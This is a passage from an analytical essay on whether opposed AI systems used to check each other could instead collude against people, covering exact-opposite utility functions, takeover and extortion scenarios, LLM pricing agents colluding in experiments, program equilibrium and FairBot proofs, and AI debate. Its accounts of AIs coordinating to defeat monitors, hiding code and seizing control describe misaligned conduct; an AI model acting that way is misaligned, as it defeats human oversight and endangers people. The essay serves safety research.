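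In Yudkowsky's example of a bargain between AI systems, from MIRI's essay, a system that secretly wants to fill the universe with staples designs tiny machines for people, and a system that secretly wants paperclips checks the design. The designer hides code in the design for a new superintelligence that will divide the universe between them, and the checker sees the code and approves the design. The two systems' goals differ but are not opposite, since the paperclip maximiser objects to staples only because they use up matter. If the checker instead wanted as few staples as possible, every staple in the designer's half would be exactly as bad for the checker as it was good for the designer, so the checker could not gain from any such offer.

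Two such systems also can't both gain by merging. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) describes an ideal bargain in which AI systems read one another's code and adopt a shared utility function, though the post expresses doubt that it would work quite like this. A merged system that gives weight *w* to *u*₁ and 1 − *w* to its opposite has the utility function (2*w* − 1)*u*₁. If the weights are equal, it is indifferent to everything. Otherwise it has the goal of whichever system got more weight, so the other system would have done better to refuse the merger.

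The proof assumes that the two systems agree about the probabilities. Suppose that instead of flipping a coin they plan to fight for the universe once people are out of the way, and each believes it has a 60 per cent chance of winning. Each then expects 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 from the takeover, compared with 0 from shutdown, so both would join. At least one of them is mistaken, because two systems with exactly opposite utilities can't both gain on average.

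If a plot amounts to a perfectly fair coin flip between two AIs with exactly opposite utility functions, it is worth the same to each as shutdown, so neither has a reason to join or expose it. Yudkowsky was therefore right to say only that one of the systems *might* have an incentive to defect. One of them has that incentive when the plot would leave it worse off than human control would.

A system that exposes the plot still prefers its own takeover to human control, 1 to 0 in the table. It exposes the plot to avoid the risk that the other system will win. If it later finds a way to seize control alone, it will want to do so, and the other system will have an equally strong reason to raise the alarm. This protects people only while neither system can take over despite the alarm.

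Exact opposition also does not make either system friendly to humans. A system that wants to minimise the number of paperclips cares no more about people than one that wants to maximise it, and it might consider people dangerous because they build paperclip factories. Cannell offered this inversion as an example of how easy the mathematics is, but conceded that it would not make the strategy useful. The equation that rules out joint gains also implies that, for any disaster, such as the death of everyone on Earth, one system prefers the disaster to human control and the other prefers human control, unless both are indifferent between them.

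### Three systems cannot all be opposites

Suppose developers want a third system, C, that is exactly opposed to both A and B. If B's utility function is −*u*₁ and C's is the negative of B's, then C's is −(−*u*₁) = *u*₁, the same as A's. C can also be A's opposite only if *u*₁ equals −*u*₁ after rescaling, which requires A to be indifferent between all outcomes. However many systems the developers add, if each is exactly opposed to A or B, the systems will form two groups, and all the systems in a group will have identical preferences.

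Exact opposition is hard to combine with the large and varied group of critics that Drexler recommends. If a proposer faces twenty critics whose goals are all exactly opposed to its own, the critics all have the same goal. Even if they make mistakes independently, a false accusation that would benefit one would benefit all twenty, and none would have a reason to object to a plan that is terrible for people but suits one of them. Giving the critics different goals would restore some variety, but at most one of those goals could be exactly opposed to the proposer's, and critics with the other goals would have room to bargain with the proposer.

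Three or more agents can still play a zero-sum game in the weaker sense that their payoffs add up to zero. For example, suppose three parties divide nine hours of computing time, and each party's payoff is its share minus three. An equal division gives everyone 0. But two of them can agree to take 4.5 hours each, which gives them 1.5 apiece and leaves the third with −3. A three-player zero-sum game therefore gives pairs a reason to cooperate at the expense of the third. If the players are two AI systems and humanity, humanity may be the one left out. So even if Cannell were right that everyone is competing for a fixed universe, the AI systems could still cooperate against people.

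### The danger of building a true opposite

The danger of building a system's exact opposite depends on what the original system values. The opposite of a paperclip maximiser would aim to eliminate paperclips, and might kill people to do so, but making people suffer would not be one of its goals. If the original system has learned everything people care about, its opposite would aim for whatever people would find worst.

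In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, an article on the mathematics and AI alignment reference site Arbital, Yudkowsky defines a hyperexistential risk as a fate worse than death, meaning any outcome worse than an AI quickly killing everyone. If an early AI contains a complete description of human values, *V*, its design differs only by a minus sign from that of an AI that maximises −*V*. An error as small as a cosmic ray striking a memory chip could conceivably flip that sign. A calculator that adds 17 and 17 to get 34 is just as close to one that gets −34, and people try to prevent such errors. But Yudkowsky thinks an AI's design should be kept further from any design that would cause the worst outcomes, because those outcomes are so bad and because most designs would never aim at them. Anyone who built the exact opposite of an AI with human values would be building the −*V* maximiser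 on purpose.

Yudkowsky prefers to leave those values out of early AIs. An early AI could perform limited tasks and avoid every side effect that its operators had not approved, without any description of what people dread more than death. If its goal were reversed, it would then aim for nothing worse than a universe of paperclips. This makes an accidental reversal less dangerous, but it creates a problem for developers who want an opposed pair. The systems that are least dangerous to reverse represent little of what people value, so they also have no reason to protect people.

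The article also considers extortion. If an AI values *V* and gives in to threats, others have a reason to threaten it with the worst possible outcome according to *V*. In ordinary extortion, both sides would rather settle than see the threat carried out. Exact opposites never both prefer a settlement, by the same proof that rules out a joint takeover. If B would rather have a payment than carry out its threat, A would rather suffer the threat than pay. B therefore can't profit from extortion, but it still has every reason to do the harm. If the two share an interest, such as survival, they can both prefer a settlement, which gives B a reason to make threats and demand payment. A third system could also extort A by threatening to give B more resources, since B would use them to do what A most wants to avoid.

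One proposed defence against threats is to give the potential victim something harmless to care about. Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, gives the example of Alice, whom Bob threatens to kill unless she pays him. Alice changes her utility function so that she also cares intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Bob should then threaten to make the sphere instead, and if negotiations fail, he makes it and Alice survives. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's page *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, Baumann published it in 2017, and Yudkowsky independently had a similar idea.

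A surrogate goal is hard to get right. Bob has to believe that Alice cares about the sphere, and making the sphere should be neither easier nor harder for him than killing her. Baumann, in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, adds that the two sides usually don't know exactly how attractive each kind of threat is to the other. Even a perfect surrogate goal would not help against an exact opposite of the original Alice, because that opposite wants her dead and has no interest in spheres, whereas Bob threatens to kill her only to get money.

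Developers could try to build the distraction into both systems. Yudkowsky's version adds a term, *W*, that makes the existence of a piece of paper with a certain long number on it the worst possible event. A system with the reversed utility function would then concentrate on making those papers instead of on causing human misery. Yudkowsky rejects this patch because the original AI would notice that nobody would ever make the papers if its utility function didn't single them out, so it would leave *W* out of any successor it built. Baumann thinks this problem can be solved, since the AI could also care about keeping its modified utility function, though he admits that it isn't clear how to implement this. Even if the patch worked for an opposed pair, the result would be poor, because nobody would survive in a universe full of these papers, which Yudkowsky considers no worse than one full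 of paperclips.

Baumann also reports that Robert Miles asked whether any utility function leads to good results when maximised without leading to bad results when minimised. In reply, the researcher Stuart Armstrong suggested picking two excellent outcomes and assigning 1 to the first, −1 to the second, and 0 to everything else. Under certain assumptions about which mixtures of outcomes are possible, an AI that maximises this function and an AI that minimises it both aim at something excellent.

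That would protect a single AI against a flipped sign, but it works badly for two opposed AIs running at the same time. The maximiser assigns −1 to the minimiser's excellent outcome and 0 to human extinction, so it prefers extinction to its rival's success. The minimiser likewise prefers extinction to the maximiser's success. If they are evenly matched, each can do no better than an expected 0, which is also the value each assigns to extinction. Developers who could specify two excellent outcomes precisely enough for this scheme would also have already solved much of the problem that made them want a second AI.

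### Would some AI systems side with people?

Cannell's more hopeful argument does not need exact opposites. He thinks it unrealistic that none of twenty advanced AI systems would be even partly aligned with human interests. The partly aligned systems would have something in common with one another and with people, so they would form a natural coalition. The rest would have random goals and could at most form an alliance of convenience that would break up after a victory. AI systems might find suitable partners by using zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, to show that their utility functions have a certain property without revealing anything else about them.

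Cannell also expects the faults of partly aligned systems to cancel out. Suppose two systems both want to preserve humans, but one wants to remove their capacity for pleasure and the other wants to increase it. A natural compromise is to preserve humans and leave that capacity unchanged. He compares the two coalitions to the Allies and the Axis in the Second World War. Another commenter objected that the Soviet Union, which did much to win that war in Europe, was hardly democratic, and that democracies readily trade with autocracies when it benefits them.

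The idea is sound even if the history is doubtful. A shared stake makes cooperation possible, and if the AI systems share a concern for people, their cooperation may help people. But the concern has to be fairly strong to prevent a takeover. If each of the two selfish systems now loses *d* if humanity dies, killing everyone and flipping a coin is worth 0.5 − *d* to each. If the alternative is shutdown, they will still do it unless *d* is at least 0.5. A weaker concern might lead them to take over and spare humanity, if that is no harder. Both would then get their 0.5, and people would survive but lose control. Cannell more or less accepts this. He puts little weight on a future in which people remain in charge and use AI systems as services, and hopes instead that humanity survives with some variable amount of power. Drexler's proposal, by contrast, is meant to keep people in charge.

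The claim that the systems' faults would cancel out also needs evidence. Cannell thinks their alignment errors are unlikely to overlap, but current language models from rival companies make the same mistakes far more often than they would if their errors were independent. That finding concerns errors of judgement, and nobody knows whether errors in learned goals follow the same pattern. If they do, the compromise among twenty partly aligned systems could preserve a fault they all share.

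*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues the opposite view by analogy with history. Oligarchs who hate each other still exploit a country together, because they can negotiate with one another faster and more precisely than with the people they exploit. The essay imagines a member of a pre-industrial tribe who tries to play two colonising nations against each other. He makes one side a sensible offer, but that side's diplomats meet their rivals many times before they meet him again. They use his offer as a bargaining chip, the rivals make a better one, and the two nations end up dividing the territory. People who tried to bargain for one superintelligence's help against another might be in the same position.

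A commenter made nearly the same coalition argument as Cannell and disputed the history. Colonial powers competed fiercely and often fought, and tribes took sides. In what is now the United States, the commenter said, the Cherokee fared much better than the Susquehannock or the Pequot, and their choice of allies probably mattered. The essay's author conceded that the coalition argument was stronger than the one the essay set out to refute, but asked how often the colonised ended up better off for playing both sides. The commenter did not claim that they generally did.

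The two arguments start from different assumptions. The common-sense case supposes that none of the AI systems cares about people, so people have to offer something in exchange for help, and they are at a severe disadvantage because the systems negotiate with one another so quickly. If an AI already cares about people, they don't have to offer it more than others do to get its help, and it can represent them in negotiations they can't follow. Slow communication is therefore a much weaker objection to relying on partly aligned AI systems than to hiring indifferent ones. But it would still make it hard for people to tell which systems are partly aligned. A zero-knowledge proof about an AI's utility function would help people only if somebody could state mathematically what property makes an AI safe, which is much of what people don't know how to do.

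People may also have something to sell to AI systems that don't care about them. *AI Rights for Human Safety* argues that trade depends on comparative advantage, meaning who gives up least by doing a job, so trade with humans could stay worthwhile for longer than most people assume. For example, if an AI can earn $10,000 an hour designing chips, it loses money by spending an hour on a warehouse inspection that a person would do for $50, even if it is the better inspector. This gives the AI a reason to trade with people only as long as it can't get more by taking over and seizing what they have, so trade is most useful alongside some other protection.

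A coalition that wins must also keep its advantage. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) argues that a large enough share of aligned AI systems could contain a rogue one, much as societies contain criminals, unless attack is far easier than defence. It also warns that competition may favour systems that put all their resources into expansion over those that use some to help people. How fast this happens depends on how much helping people slows growth. Suppose the two groups start out equal in size, and helping people reduces the aligned group's growth rate by 1 per cent. After the other group has doubled 100 times, the aligned group has doubled 99 times and is half as large. If the reduction is 10 per cent, the aligned group has doubled only 90 times and is about a thousandth of the other group's size.

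## How rivals come to cooperate: pricing algorithms and programs that read each other's code

Two AI systems can fail to cooperate even when both would gain from it. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, two faulty systems expose each other although both would prefer mutual silence. To collude, they need something that leaves each of them worse off for betraying the other. Rivals that meet repeatedly can threaten to retaliate. Programs that can read each other's code can collude even if they meet only once.

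### Why repeated rivals can keep prices high

Suppose two firms, A and B, sell the same product, and each sets a high or a low price every week. The table lists their weekly profits, with A's first.

| | B prices high | B prices low |
|---|---|---|
| **A prices high** | 10, 10 | 0, 18 |
| **A prices low** | 18, 0 | 4, 4 |

In any single week, a low price earns a seller more whatever its rival does, so both price low and earn 4. But suppose the sellers expect to keep competing indefinitely, and each prices high until its rival prices low, then prices low forever. Game theorists call this rule a grim trigger.

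Whether this keeps prices high depends on how much the sellers care about future profits. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight a seller gives to next week's profit compared with this week's. A profit of 10 is then worth 10δ if it comes next week and 10δ² if it comes the week after.

1. A seller that keeps its price high earns 10 every week. This is worth 10 + 10δ + 10δ² + …, which adds up to 10/(1 − δ).
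2. A seller that undercuts its rival earns 18 this week and 4 in every later week, which is worth 18 + 4δ/(1 − δ).
3. Pricing high is at least as good if 10/(1 − δ) ≥ 18 + 4δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 10 ≥ 18 − 14δ, so δ must be at least 8/14, or about 0.57.

The weight can reflect impatience or the chance that there will be no next week. For the two faulty AI systems, which get 3 for exposing a silent partner, 2 for mutual silence and 1 for mutual exposure, the same calculation gives a threshold of one half. Overseers can remove this incentive to stay silent by pairing systems so that the same two are unlikely to meet again, which is why Drexler prefers one-off decisions. A known end date has the same effect. Nobody can punish a betrayal in the last round, so both sides betray then, which leaves them nothing to lose by betraying in the round before, and so on back to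 the start.

Slow detection also makes collusion harder. If a seller can undercut for two weeks before its rival notices, it earns 18 in each of them, and the condition becomes 14δ² ≥ 8. The threshold for δ rises from 0.57 to about 0.76.

The threshold also depends on how opposed the sellers are. Suppose they mostly compete over a fixed amount of business. If one seller undercuts the other, it earns 8 and its rival earns 0. If both set low prices, each earns 4, and if both set high prices, each earns 4 + *g*. When *g* is 0, the profits always total 8, so the game is constant-sum. The same steps as before give δ ≥ 1 − *g*/4. The threshold is 0.75 when *g* is 1 and 0.975 when *g* is 0.1. As *g* approaches 0, the threshold approaches 1, which no seller that discounts the future at all can reach. Nearly opposed rivals must therefore be very patient to collude by threatening each other.

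### What pricing programs have done in experiments

Economists have tested whether pricing programs find such arrangements without instructions to collude. Calvano and colleagues (2020) ran the best-known early experiment, using sellers that set prices by Q-learning. A Q-learning program estimates the long-run profit from each price in each situation. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tries another, and updates its estimates after each round. After enough training, these sellers kept prices above the competitive level (the equilibrium price if they met only once). When one cut its price, the other responded with low prices that gradually rose again, a pattern similar to grim trigger but milder.

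*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tests language models in nearly the same market. The two firms' products differ slightly, so the cheaper firm wins more customers but not all of them. Each product costs 1 to make, the competitive price is about 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.93. In each of 300 rounds, a separate copy of GPT-4 set each firm's price after seeing up to 100 rounds of prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. The models were told to maximise long-run profit but not that their rival was a computer, and they could not send messages.

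The researchers ran 21 trials with each of two versions of the instructions. One told the model to avoid anything that undermined profitability. The other reminded it that a price below its competitor's would usually sell more. Both led to prices above the competitive level in the last 50 rounds. With the first version, total profits came close to a monopolist's, and some prices were higher than a monopolist would charge. These trials used GPT-4, an older model. An August 2026 version of the paper reports that the results also hold for GPT-5.2.

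High prices could mean that the models are bad at competing, so Fish and colleagues looked for signs of threats. Each model tended to lower its price after its rival did, and to keep it lower for several rounds. Of the 88,419 sentences in the models' notes, 239 mentioned a price war, nearly all of them about avoiding one. This is weak evidence by itself because the mentions were so rare. The researchers then rewound the trials to an early round and replaced a model's notes with a sentence urging it to avoid a price war. The model set substantially higher prices than it had the first time. Fear of retaliation can therefore raise prices, though we can't tell from this experiment how much it raised them in the original trials.

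Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found less collusion. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76 per cent of trials with the first version of the instructions and 29 per cent with the second, where the average price was below the competitive level. Garra also tried three remedies. A warning in the instructions lowered prices, but not to the competitive level. Deducting expected damages for overcharging brought them close to that level, and adding a third seller that priced at random lowered them further. Changing the sellers' incentives worked better than telling them not to collude, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to reward AI systems for exposing each other.

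The calculation about patience also matches experimental results fairly well. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* compares language-model sellers told to maximise profit over a long horizon with others told to care only about the present. The table shows how far prices ended above the competitive level.

| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted models | about 0% |
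| Two patient models | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with full price data, one with less | 7% |
| One large model, one smaller model | 21% |
| One language model, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |

These results support several of Drexler's conditions, with qualifications. Five sellers colluded much less than two did, but three sellers reached higher prices than two. Pairing different kinds of algorithm disrupted cooperation, but pairing a large and a small language model did not, because the small one followed the large one's prices. Developers who want a varied group of AI systems may therefore gain little from choosing models of different sizes.

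How a company sets up its models can matter as much as which models it uses. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a harsher market where the cheaper seller gets every customer. Models that set a price every round after reading the full history, including their rival's prices, kept prices high. When the models instead read a summary and issued a plan for the next 25 rounds, prices fell towards the competitive level.

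Learning programs do not always come to collude. In the same study, Bichler and colleagues paired seven standard learning algorithms in all 28 combinations, and after ten million rounds 25 of the 28 markets had ended up at competitive prices. In one of the exceptions, two simple programs that favour prices they are still uncertain about kept their prices near the maximum, although they learned only from their own profits and had no explicit model of their rival. This meets the broad definition of collusion, since customers lose the benefit of competition whether or not the programs make threats.

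Learned cooperation may also depend on the partner. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, notes that Q-learning sellers stop colluding when they meet a new rival, whereas a language model can keep colluding.

### Programs that cooperate with copies of themselves

The methods so far require repeated interaction. Suppose instead that each of the two faulty AI systems must decide just once whether to expose the other, but can read the other's complete code first. One possible program stays silent if the other program's text is identical to its own, and exposes the other system otherwise. Such a program can be written because a standard programming technique lets a program refer to its own full text.

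Two copies of this program recognise each other, stay silent and get 2 each. If one owner switches to any other program, the remaining copy will expose it, and the new program can get at most 1. Neither owner gains by changing programs alone, so the two copies are in equilibrium even though mutual silence is not an equilibrium of the ordinary game. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium in 2004. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) call the program CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* and credit earlier versions to Howard and McAfee.

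Program equilibrium requires no patience, so systems that are nearly opposed can use it too. In the market where the sellers compete for business worth 8, two copies of CliqueBot that price high earn 4 + *g* each, while any program that replaced one of them would earn at most 4. The arrangement therefore holds for any common gain above zero.

But CliqueBot is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy, which doesn't change what the program does, makes the two defect against each other. An exact match would be just as hard to maintain between two language models with different training or instructions.

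### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues analyse a more flexible program, FairBot, which stays silent if it can prove that the other program will stay silent towards it, and otherwise exposes the other program. FairBot is safe from exploitation because it cannot prove a false statement in a sound system of logic, so it never stays silent towards a program that betrays it.

When FairBot meets another FairBot, both stay silent. Vladimir Slepnev showed this using a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. The result is less obvious here because each will stay silent only if it can prove that the other will, and what the other does seems to depend on what the first will do. Both staying silent and both exposing each other therefore look consistent. If they tried to find out by running each other's code, neither would ever finish.

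Löb's theorem concerns formal systems of logic strong enough to describe arithmetic and their own proofs. Suppose such a system can prove the statement "if *P* has a proof, then *P* is true". According to the theorem, the system can then prove *P* itself. For two FairBots, the argument goes like this:

1. Let *P* be the statement that both programs stay silent.
2. Suppose *P* has a proof. The first program can then prove that the second will stay silent, so the first stays silent, and the same is true the other way round. So if *P* has a proof, *P* is true.
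3. Step 2 uses only what the programs' code does, so the formal system can prove it as well.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove *P*.
5. Each program finds a proof that the other will stay silent, and both stay silent.

Step 4 relies on a statement that refers to itself. Let *L* be the statement "if *L* has a proof, then *P* is true". Suppose *L* has a proof. The formal system can check that proof, so it can also prove that *L* has a proof. From this and *L*, it can prove *P*. Step 3 established that if *P* has a proof, then *P* is true. So if *L* has a proof, *P* is true, which is what *L* states. This proves *L*, so *L* has a proof, and therefore *P* is true. The formal system can carry out every step of this reasoning, so it proves *P*.

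The result depends on which proof the programs look for. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) compares FairBot with a program that sounds more trusting, which stays silent unless it can prove that the other will expose it. Swapping silence and exposure everywhere in FairBot's code produces this second program, and the same swap turns the proof that two FairBots stay silent into a proof that two of the trusting programs expose each other. When the trusting program meets FairBot, it stays silent and FairBot exposes it.

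Two FairBots can cooperate even if different people wrote them in different programming languages, and their formal systems need not be identical. But FairBot also stays silent towards a program that always stays silent, even though it could get 3 by exposing that program. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which, before staying silent, also requires a proof that the other program would expose a program that always exposes its partner. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but it exposes a program that always stays silent.

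No real program can search through infinitely many proofs, but the FairBot result also holds for programs that only check proofs up to some length, as long as the limit is high enough. Duclaux and colleagues have confirmed results of this kind in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical proof.

### How much do the programs need to see?

Nobody can currently prove what a large language model will do by reading its weights, as they might with a short program's code. A company might also let another company's model question its own model but not inspect the weights. Duclaux and colleagues therefore extended the theory to programs that receive only partial information about each other.

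If both programs can change any of their choices without changing what the other sees, reading each other's code doesn't help them, and the only stable outcomes are the ordinary equilibria of the game. Two AI systems that can secretly switch from silence to exposure are therefore back in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Duclaux and colleagues compare this with testing a model by asking it questions. If the model can distinguish the test from the real situation, its answers reveal little about what it will do later. The same problem would therefore also make it harder for AI systems to trust each other. In the researchers' simulations of the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency led to more cooperation, both in the possible equilibria and in the behaviour that evolved as successful programs became more common.

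Cooperation doesn't require perfect proofs. Suppose each of the two faulty AI systems predicts what the other will do, is right with probability *q*, and copies the predicted choice. A system that stays silent gets 2 if its partner predicts correctly and 0 otherwise, an average of 2*q*. A system that exposes its partner gets 1 if the partner predicts correctly and 3 otherwise, an average of 3 − 2*q*. Silence is better on average whenever *q* is above 75 per cent.

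This threshold is higher when the sellers' interests are almost opposed. In the market with business worth 8, the sellers have to be right with probability above 8/(8 + *g*), where *g* is the amount high prices add to each seller's profit. That is about 89 per cent when *g* is 1 and about 99 per cent when it is 0.1. A small shared gain is therefore enough only if the sellers read each other's code almost perfectly.

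### Language models in open-source games

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well language models can predict what a program will do. They gave the models 239 programs that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers removed the comments and descriptive names of the strategies, and 84 per cent of the time even when they replaced every name in the code with meaningless text. Newer models are probably better. But these were mostly programs designed to play a simple game, which are much easier to understand than another language model's weights.

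The researchers then had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each copy could read its opponent's previous program before writing a new one. The researchers told some copies to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. The models responded to each other's strategies in about 90 per cent of cases, but their programs soon stopped examining the opponent's code during play. In the prisoner's dilemma they settled on simple rules based on the opponent's past moves, such as cooperating until the other defects and then defecting in response. Each program played ten rounds at a time, so this experiment is better evidence that models cooperate through repetition than that they have rediscovered FairBot.

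It is also evidence that cooperation isn't inevitable. The researchers used the scores to simulate a population in which more successful types of model spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, both the cooperative and the deceptive models could take over and remain stable. In a second game, about collecting coins, the plain score-maximisers took over whatever the starting mixture.

Plain-English descriptions of strategies may be more realistic than code. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) ran a tournament between nine such descriptions. In each round, one strategy controlled a sum of money and could split it equally or keep it all, and a language model made the decision after reading both strategies. The highest scorer shared only with strategies that would share with it, and the purely selfish strategy came last. This result is partly due to the choice of strategies, most of which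 rewarded cooperators, and to the payoffs, under which receiving one share made up for giving about five. Glass contrasts it with a 2013 tournament in which contestants submitted programs that could read each other's code. Reading the code was so difficult that the top three programs ignored it and played at random.

Some models cooperate without reading each other's code if they are told that the other player is similar enough to them. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, and eight almost always defected. The researchers then told the models how similar the other player was to them, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. Six models never cooperated at 0 per cent and reached full cooperation between 60 and 80 per cent.

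Many of the models treated the similarity score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, and assumed that the other player would otherwise defect. For each of the two faulty AI systems, staying silent would then be worth twice the similarity score and exposing the other would be worth 1, so silence is better when the score is above 50 per cent. This is close to the reasoning that Drexler's reader attributed to copies of the same model. Philosophers dispute whether it is sound, since one system's choice doesn't cause the other's. GPT 5.4 mini raised that objection and defected at every similarity level.

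The effect isn't very reliable. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70 per cent of trials when the score was 80 per cent, but never when the two players were supposedly identical. The researchers collected only ten answers for each setting. Some models responded even to randomly generated scores, and cooperation became much harder with more than two players. Still, overseers who tell two models that they are similar may make collusion more likely, and so might a model that infers the similarity itself.

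### What the folk theorem offers, and why exact opposites get nothing

Repeated play and code-reading make the same kinds of bargain possible. The result relies on the idea of a security level, which is the most a player can guarantee itself on average, whatever the other player does. In the first pricing game, each seller's security level is 4, because it earns at least 4 by pricing low.

The folk theorem states that if the players in a repeated game are patient enough, some equilibrium produces any pair of average payoffs that they could produce together and that gives each of them more than its security level. Each player does its part of the plan, and if one deviates, the other holds it down to its security level for long enough to make the deviation unprofitable. Barasz and colleagues mention similar theorems, by Fortnow and by Kalai and colleagues, for programs that read each other's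 code. A program carries out its part if the other program is the agreed one and punishes it otherwise, so one round is enough.

The theorem permits a wide range of outcomes. The two sellers could both price high and earn 10 each, or take turns undercutting and earn 9 each. They could also both price high half the time and let B undercut A the other half, so that A averages 5 and B averages 14. Even this lopsided deal leaves both above 4. Pricing low forever is also an equilibrium. As Bichler and colleagues put it, the theory describes which outcomes players can sustain but doesn't predict which one they will reach.

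When two players' payoffs are exact opposites, the wide range of possible payoffs shrinks to a single point. Suppose a programmer hides a flaw in one of three files and a reviewer has time to inspect two. The reviewer gets 1 if it finds the flaw and −1 if it doesn't, and the programmer gets the opposite. The reviewer can pick two files at random, which finds the flaw two times out of three and guarantees it an average of ⅔ − ⅓ = ⅓. The programmer can guarantee itself an average of −⅓ by picking a file at random. Any arrangement that both accept must therefore give the reviewer at least ⅓ and the programmer at least −⅓. Because their payoffs always add up to zero, they must get exactly ⅓ and −⅓, the same as they would get without any arrangement.

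The same argument applies to every zero-sum game with two players and finitely many choices. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that each such game has a value, *v*, that the first player can guarantee while the second guarantees −*v*. The only payoffs both players can accept are *v* and −*v*, no matter how patient they are or how well they understand each other's code. This extends the earlier proof about exact opposites from single plans to strategies of reward and punishment.

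Systems with exactly opposed utility functions also have a reason to hide their code, since whatever one gains by reading the other's code, the other loses. If the author can read which two files the reviewer will pick, it will put the flaw in the third and win every time. Partly opposed systems, by contrast, may both want their code to be readable.

### Merging two utility functions

Systems that can read each other's code might even stop being rivals, by building a single successor that maximises a weighted sum of their utility functions, *w*·*u*₁ + (1 − *w*)·*u*₂, and handing it everything they control. Neither system would then have the means to break the agreement, so they wouldn't need threats or repeated interaction to enforce it.

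In the earlier example, a data centre can go wholly to A, wholly to B, or half to each. A values these outcomes at 10, 0 and 6, and B values them at 0, 10 and 6. The merged system values them at 10*w*, 10(1 − *w*) and 6. It therefore divides the data centre evenly if *w* is between 0.4 and 0.6, which gives A and B 6 each, compared with an average of 5 from a coin toss. If *w* is above 0.6, the merged system gives everything to A, so B would refuse to merge on those terms.

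The weights have no meaning until the systems agree on a scale, because multiplying all of A's utilities by 10 leaves A's preferences unchanged but gives them ten times the weight in the sum. Each system therefore has a reason to exaggerate the strength of its preferences, unless the other can check. A merger might not need a written formula for either utility function. If each system had a distinct part of its network that scored outcomes, the successor could average the two scores. But a trained network may have no such part, or the part may be too entangled with the rest of the network to extract. The systems would also have to verify that neither withheld resources from the merger.

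Merging two systems with exactly opposite utility functions remains useless even if all of this works, because the weighted sum of their utilities reduces to (2*w* − 1)*u*₁. Equal weights leave the merged system indifferent between all outcomes, and even a 51 per cent weight on the first system's utility makes the merged system maximise *u*₁ alone.

### Can people still play such systems off against each other?

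In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argues that schemes for playing AI systems off against each other stop working once the systems can coordinate by reasoning about each other's code. He says they don't need to be certain about the code, and that any group of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave like a single agent. He also thinks people can't take part in this coordination, because they can't reliably reason about the code of a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Christiano both worked on the 2014 paper about FairBot, but Christiano doubts that collusion is inevitable, and Drexler cites him on this.

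The theorems support an important part of this by showing that two selfish systems can cooperate even if they meet only once and can't sign an enforceable contract. FairBot can cooperate with programs whose code differs from its own, and they can never exploit it. The threshold for *q* shows that good predictions can replace proofs. Overseers who separate two systems and use each of them once remove the threat of retaliation, but the systems may still cooperate.

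But these results show only that cooperation is possible. Mutual exposure remains an equilibrium even when both programs are fully readable, and two programs with the more trusting rule end up there. The folk theorem also allows many different bargains and does not determine which one the systems will choose. A group that behaves like a single agent would also have to settle on one. Yudkowsky might reply that superintelligences would be good at this, and they may be, but that is a prediction that does not follow from the theorems.

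The theorems also assume that the program each system reads is the one that actually runs, and that neither system can secretly change it. Overseers control much of this for present AI systems. They decide whether a critic can see the proposer's weights, its instructions or only its answers, and they can change the instructions after the other system has read them. A superintelligence might infer a great deal from very little, in which case withholding code would protect people less. It is an open question how much it could infer about another superintelligence, which would presumably be just as hard to predict.

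Finally, the claim fails for exact opposites, as Yudkowsky acknowledged in a comment under Drexler's post. Near-opposites are safer than the theory of perfect code-reading suggests, because to cooperate they would have to predict each other almost without error. That protection weakens as the systems get better at prediction.

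## Debate between two models before a judge

Debate is the best-developed scheme for giving AI systems opposed rewards. Two copies of a model argue about a question, a judge picks the winner, and whatever one copy gains the other loses. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training models this way for tasks too complicated for people to judge directly. For example, a person who can't tell whether a long program is safe may still be able to tell which of two debaters is right about one line of it.

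Both debaters see the question and state answers of their own choosing, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. People don't have time to judge every debate, so a model trained to predict human verdicts can judge most of them. After training, developers can skip the debate and use a debater's opening answer.

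### How honesty is supposed to win

Irving and colleagues imagine two debaters, Alice and Bob, arguing about where the judge should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. The judge would pick Bob because Bali sounds warmer. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, which would win her the debate if it ended there. But Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater sees no way to change the judge's mind and gives up.

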